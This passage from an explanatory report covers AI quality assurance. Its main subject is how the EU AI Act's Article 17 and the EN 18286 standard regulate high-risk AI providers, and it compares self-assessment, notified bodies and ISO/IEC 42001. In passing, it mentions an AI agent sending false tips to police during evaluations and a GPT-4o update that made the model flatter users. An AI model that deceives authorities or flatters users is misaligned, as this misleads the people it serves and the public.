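A sensible procedure would let two people quickly approve a return to a version that has already passed its tests and been widely used, because its faults are mostly known. A new instruction written in a hurry should also need a second person's approval, but the full tests should follow within a day or two. If it fails them, the company can withdraw it.

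Some safety measures are harder to speed up, and they can delay other safety work. Anthropic's month-long freeze on changes to its training tasks gave staff time to find flawed ones, but such a freeze can also hold up new tasks designed to make a model behave better. After the July incidents, the company stopped outside partners' cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models while it added safeguards, which temporarily reduced testing of the models that most needed it.

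Turning off the internet during evaluations involves a similar trade-off. Testing a model on saved web pages prevents it from sending false tips to the police, but may not reveal how it behaves on a live site that changes or refuses a request. Validation is meant to test a system under real conditions, which for an AI agent include other people's websites. Anthropic's plan to restore access only after confirming that its monitoring works is a reasonable compromise, provided that the monitoring can catch kinds of misbehaviour nobody has seen yet.

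## What does European law now require, and what will be checked?

OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic decided for themselves which checks to run before a release. Article 17 of the EU's AI Act will give providers of high-risk AI systems less choice by requiring them to set up and maintain a quality management system. A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. This requirement does not apply yet, so nobody can measure its effect.

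### Who needs a quality system, and from when

Some AI systems are high-risk because of what people use them for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and rating people's credit. Others are high-risk because they are regulated products, or safety components of such products, that already need an outside assessment. *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), written for customers of the certifier BSI, gives the example of AI in medical devices.

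A provider can decide that a system with a listed use poses no significant risk and is therefore exempt. The provider must document its reasoning before release and register the system, and an authority can ask to see the assessment. A wrong exemption would remove every later control, much as Boeing's underestimate of the MCAS hazard weakened later checks.

The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, partly because the technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the European standards bodies missed an April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025.

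Systems already on the market on those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that first sells a job-ranking program in November 2027 can keep selling it without an Article 17 quality system as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The exemption gives companies a reason to avoid updating an old model even if it is becoming less accurate, as with the "Big Freeze" in certified aircraft software.

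Providers must carry out Article 17 in proportion to their size, but with enough rigour to comply with the rest of the Act. Independent small and medium-sized enterprises, as the EU defines them, may also meet some of the article's requirements in a simplified way, which the Commission has yet to set out in guidelines. Before the amendments, only the very smallest firms could do this.

Lighter duties for small firms fit the evidence from small software projects and small Alberta employers, where formal processes and safety audits made little difference. But a ten-person company can sell a program that screens a million job applicants, so a firm's size is a poor guide to how many people its mistakes could harm.

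### What Article 17 lists

The newsletter article *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, by adamleonsmith, lists the elements that a provider's quality system must contain. The table pairs them with what a fictional maker of a job-ranking program might do.

| Article 17 requires procedures for | Example for the job-ranking program |
|---|---|
| Complying with the Act, including when the system changes | Decide in advance which kinds of retraining need a new assessment |
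| Design, design verification and quality control | Turn "fair to older applicants" into a limit that a tester can check |
| Testing before, during and after development | Repeat the test for older applicants before each release and every month afterwards |
| Technical specifications | List the standards used, and say how the company covers anything they leave out |
| Data management | Record where the training applications came from, who labelled them and what the team removed |
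| Risk management | List the ways in which the program could wrongly reject someone |
| Monitoring after release | Compare the program's rankings with employers' later decisions |
| Reporting serious incidents | Name the person who decides whether to notify the authorities |
| Communicating with authorities, customers and suppliers | Give regulators and customers a contact who can answer their questions |
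| Records, resources and responsibilities | Say who can stop a release, and keep the evidence behind each decision |

A pump maker would recognise nearly all of the procedures that Article 17 requires. The main addition is data management, which covers collecting, labelling, filtering and storing data. Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for the system itself, including its data, logs, human oversight, accuracy and security.

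### EN 18286 and the presumption of conformity

CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, wrote EN 18286 to turn Article 17 into requirements that an auditor can check. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, records that they adopted the standard on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal. This made it the first harmonised standard for the AI Act.

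The standard is mainly for providers of high-risk systems in any sector. Naderi and colleagues describe it as having two layers. One covers the organisation's leadership, planning, staff skills and internal reviews, among other things. The other covers each product, from risk analysis and design through verification and validation to monitoring and incident reports. The October 2025 draft, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), also has clauses on suppliers, changes to AI systems and nonconformities (failures to meet a requirement).

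EN 18286 defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights. ISO 9001's vocabulary defines it as meeting the requirements of customers and other interested parties. The customer for a job-ranking program is the employer, who may be satisfied while the program rejects good applicants because of their age. Under EN 18286, treating applicants unlawfully is a quality failure even if no customer complains. An annex to the draft covers consulting affected people about their rights, but only as guidance.

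A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding legislation, according to the European Commission's reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. This "presumption of conformity" means that authorities start by assuming the company's quality system is adequate, although they can still find that it isn't. Companies don't have to use the standard, but one that doesn't must show in some other way that it meets Article 17.

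The presumption covers only what the standard covers. Separate standards on risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity are still being developed. So for now, a company can be presumed to have a proper procedure for testing accuracy, but not to have a program that is accurate enough.

It was once less clear whether the presumption covered Article 17. The European Commission's *standardisation request ai act main document and annexes* described it as applying to Articles 9 to 15, not Article 17. The 2026 amendments refer to a presumption for providers' obligations as well, and CEN and CENELEC present EN 18286 as a route to complying with Article 17.

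If the standard turns out to be inadequate, the European Parliament or a member state can object to it. The Commission can then restrict or withdraw the presumption.

### How EN 18286 differs from ISO/IEC 42001

Some AI developers already hold certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that covers how an organisation governs its AI work as a whole and lets it choose its controls from a list. EN 18286 covers a defined set of AI systems, and the provider must produce evidence for each one.

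If the maker of the job-ranking program holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an auditor has checked that the company assessed its risks and chose its controls, including any on data, in a reasonable way. EN 18286 requires the company to have data management procedures for the program whatever it thinks of the risk. According to adamleonsmith, a harmonised standard may not leave such choices to the provider, and the EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the Act.

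Naderi and colleagues find that ISO/IEC 42001 has no counterpart to Article 17's requirements for a compliance strategy, serious incident reports or communication with authorities. But it overlaps heavily with EN 18286 on leadership, planning, staff and internal review, so a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 would not have to start again.

A provider without high-risk systems can also adopt EN 18286, but it would gain less. Naderi and colleagues judge that an auditor could apply just under half of the clauses to such a provider as written. The standard defines quality as meeting legal requirements, most of which don't apply to this provider, so a certificate would mean very little.

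### One provider, two assessments

If the company that makes the hypothetical nodule detector also sold the job-ranking program, one quality system could cover both products, but each would need a different assessment.

The company that makes a job-ranking program can do its own assessment. It checks that its quality system meets Article 17 and that the technical documentation shows compliance with the other requirements, then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. Nobody outside the company has to read the documentation or test the program before the first employer uses it. Among the high-risk uses listed in the law, only biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, can currently require an outside assessment. BSI, which sells such assessments, wrongly states on one of its slides that every provider of high-risk AI will need one.

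The nodule detector is a medical device that must be assessed by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products under EU law. The notified body already examines the detector under device law, and the AI Act's requirements become part of that assessment. The company can add the Article 17 procedures to its existing ISO 13485 system instead of running a separate one.

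The notified body reviews the technical documentation, audits the quality system and then monitors that system. If the evidence is insufficient, it can ask for more evidence or further tests. If it is not satisfied with the company's own tests, it must run suitable tests itself. So if the company reports that the detector found 57 of 60 nodules and the reviewer accepts this as meeting the 90% requirement, no outside test of the detector is required.

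Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it follows harmonised standards. For a product that contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do so only if harmonised standards, or specifications the Commission adopts in their place, cover all the requirements for the AI system. Most of those standards are unfinished, so manufacturers cannot yet use them to skip the notified body.

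The distinction that Buscemi and colleagues draw between checking records and testing behaviour matters more than who does the checking. For the nodule detector, it might look like this:

| Requirement | Check that reads records | Check that tests the system or its data |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Does the file give the source of every scan? | Specialists relabel 300 random scans and count the disagreements |
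| Accuracy | Does the company's report meet its own limit? | The assessor runs the detector on scans that the company has never seen |
| Human oversight | Do the instructions tell radiologists that they can overrule the detector? | The assessor measures how often they do so when it is wrong |
| Logs | Is there a procedure for keeping logs? | The assessor picks one scan and uses the log to find which version analysed it |
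| Changes | Did someone sign the approval for each version? | The assessor repeats the release tests on the version that hospitals are using |

After release, national authorities supervise most systems. The EU's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions that include medical devices. The office can enter premises, copy records, question staff, and order a company to give it access to an AI system. These powers would let it compare the company's file with the product. Self-assessment does not guarantee that any outsider will make this comparison. The value of these powers will depend on how often the office uses them and whether its staff know what to test.

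### What the standard could improve

With a common standard, each company doesn't have to work out what "design control" or "data management" means, and buyers and authorities have something specific to ask for. CEN and CENELEC argue in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* that the standard provides legal certainty and turns the law into usable engineering practice. The consumer body ANEC, which helped to write the standard, expects it to protect people better from unsafe, unfair or misleading AI, according to CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). These are predictions by organisations that worked on the standard.

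The duty to report serious incidents may do more good than the internal procedures. A developer that learns its program has wrongly rejected thousands of people would have to tell an authority, which could then warn other developers and check their products for the same fault. The benefit will depend on enforcement, as the under-reporting of problems with medical devices shows.

Authorities could also demand a provider's change records, whereas outsiders had to rely on what the company chose to disclose about Grok.

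### Paper, thresholds, cost and closed meetings

Critics can reasonably object that auditors will find EN 18286's paperwork easier to check than a product's safety. Most providers of systems with listed uses will assess their own compliance, and the Gujarat experiment showed that even outside auditors report overly favourable results when the company they inspect chooses and pays them. A company could write a procedure for every row of the Article 17 table, follow it carelessly and still have a complete file.

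EN 18286 also sets no minimum level of performance. The maker of the job-ranking program must set limits and test against them, but it chooses those limits itself. The planned standard on accuracy and robustness may help, although a single figure is unlikely to suit both a nodule detector and a CV sorter. Bisconti and Galisai's proposal, in which general standards define methods and each sector sets its own thresholds, would fill this gap better.

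There is little evidence on the cost of compliance. The 2026 amendments give no figures, but they state that the burden has been heavier than expected and attribute this to late standards and slow national preparations. Some of the burden should therefore shrink as standards appear. The delay also means that applicants and patients will wait longer for any protection the rules provide.

Harmonised standards have legal effects, but the public cannot read the agendas and minutes of the committee that writes them, or see a list of its members. Outsiders therefore cannot find out who argued for or against a particular clause, even though Article 17 will require providers to keep records and say who is responsible for what. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about the lack of access and claimed that a few large companies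 dominate the work. According to the Ombudsman, the Commission has given data protection and copyright as reasons for keeping the minutes private.

The process is partly open. Standards bodies across Europe could comment on the draft of EN 18286 for 12 weeks, and the committee's 17 partner organisations include trade unions and equality bodies. Seven Commission officials also observe the committee's work. But a faster procedure may reduce the influence of comments. CEN and CENELEC (2025) introduced an exceptional procedure that lets a draft AI standard skip the final vote if it passes public consultation, with comments held over for the next version.

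In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out in a letter to the Commission (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*) that the court had not decided whether this extends to minutes and lists of participants. She closed her inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). Two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) announced that she had nevertheless asked the Commission for more openness.

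### What general-purpose models must do

Article 17 would probably not have covered the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, or the change to Grok's instructions, because a general chatbot is not on the list of high-risk uses. Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for these models. It instead points developers to a voluntary Code of Practice, which they can use to show that they comply but which gives them no presumption of conformity.

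One of its commitments concerns who manages systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a developer must assign:

- Risk oversight means supervising how the company manages risk.
- Risk ownership means managing the risks of particular models.
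- Risk support and monitoring means helping the owners and checking their work.
- Risk assurance means giving the company's leaders an independent view of whether the arrangements work.

The developer must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture in which they take a reasoned and balanced approach to risk.

The requirement for resources makes sense, since the safety lead in the experiment with AI agents had both the duty to check everyone's code and the power to change it. But splitting responsibility among four roles could lead each person to assume that another is checking, as the data team and the legal department did at one company.

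Risk culture is harder to check, because a company can easily write a policy that encourages staff to speak up. An assessor would learn more by asking for an example of a release that the company delayed because someone raised doubts, and then talking to that person.
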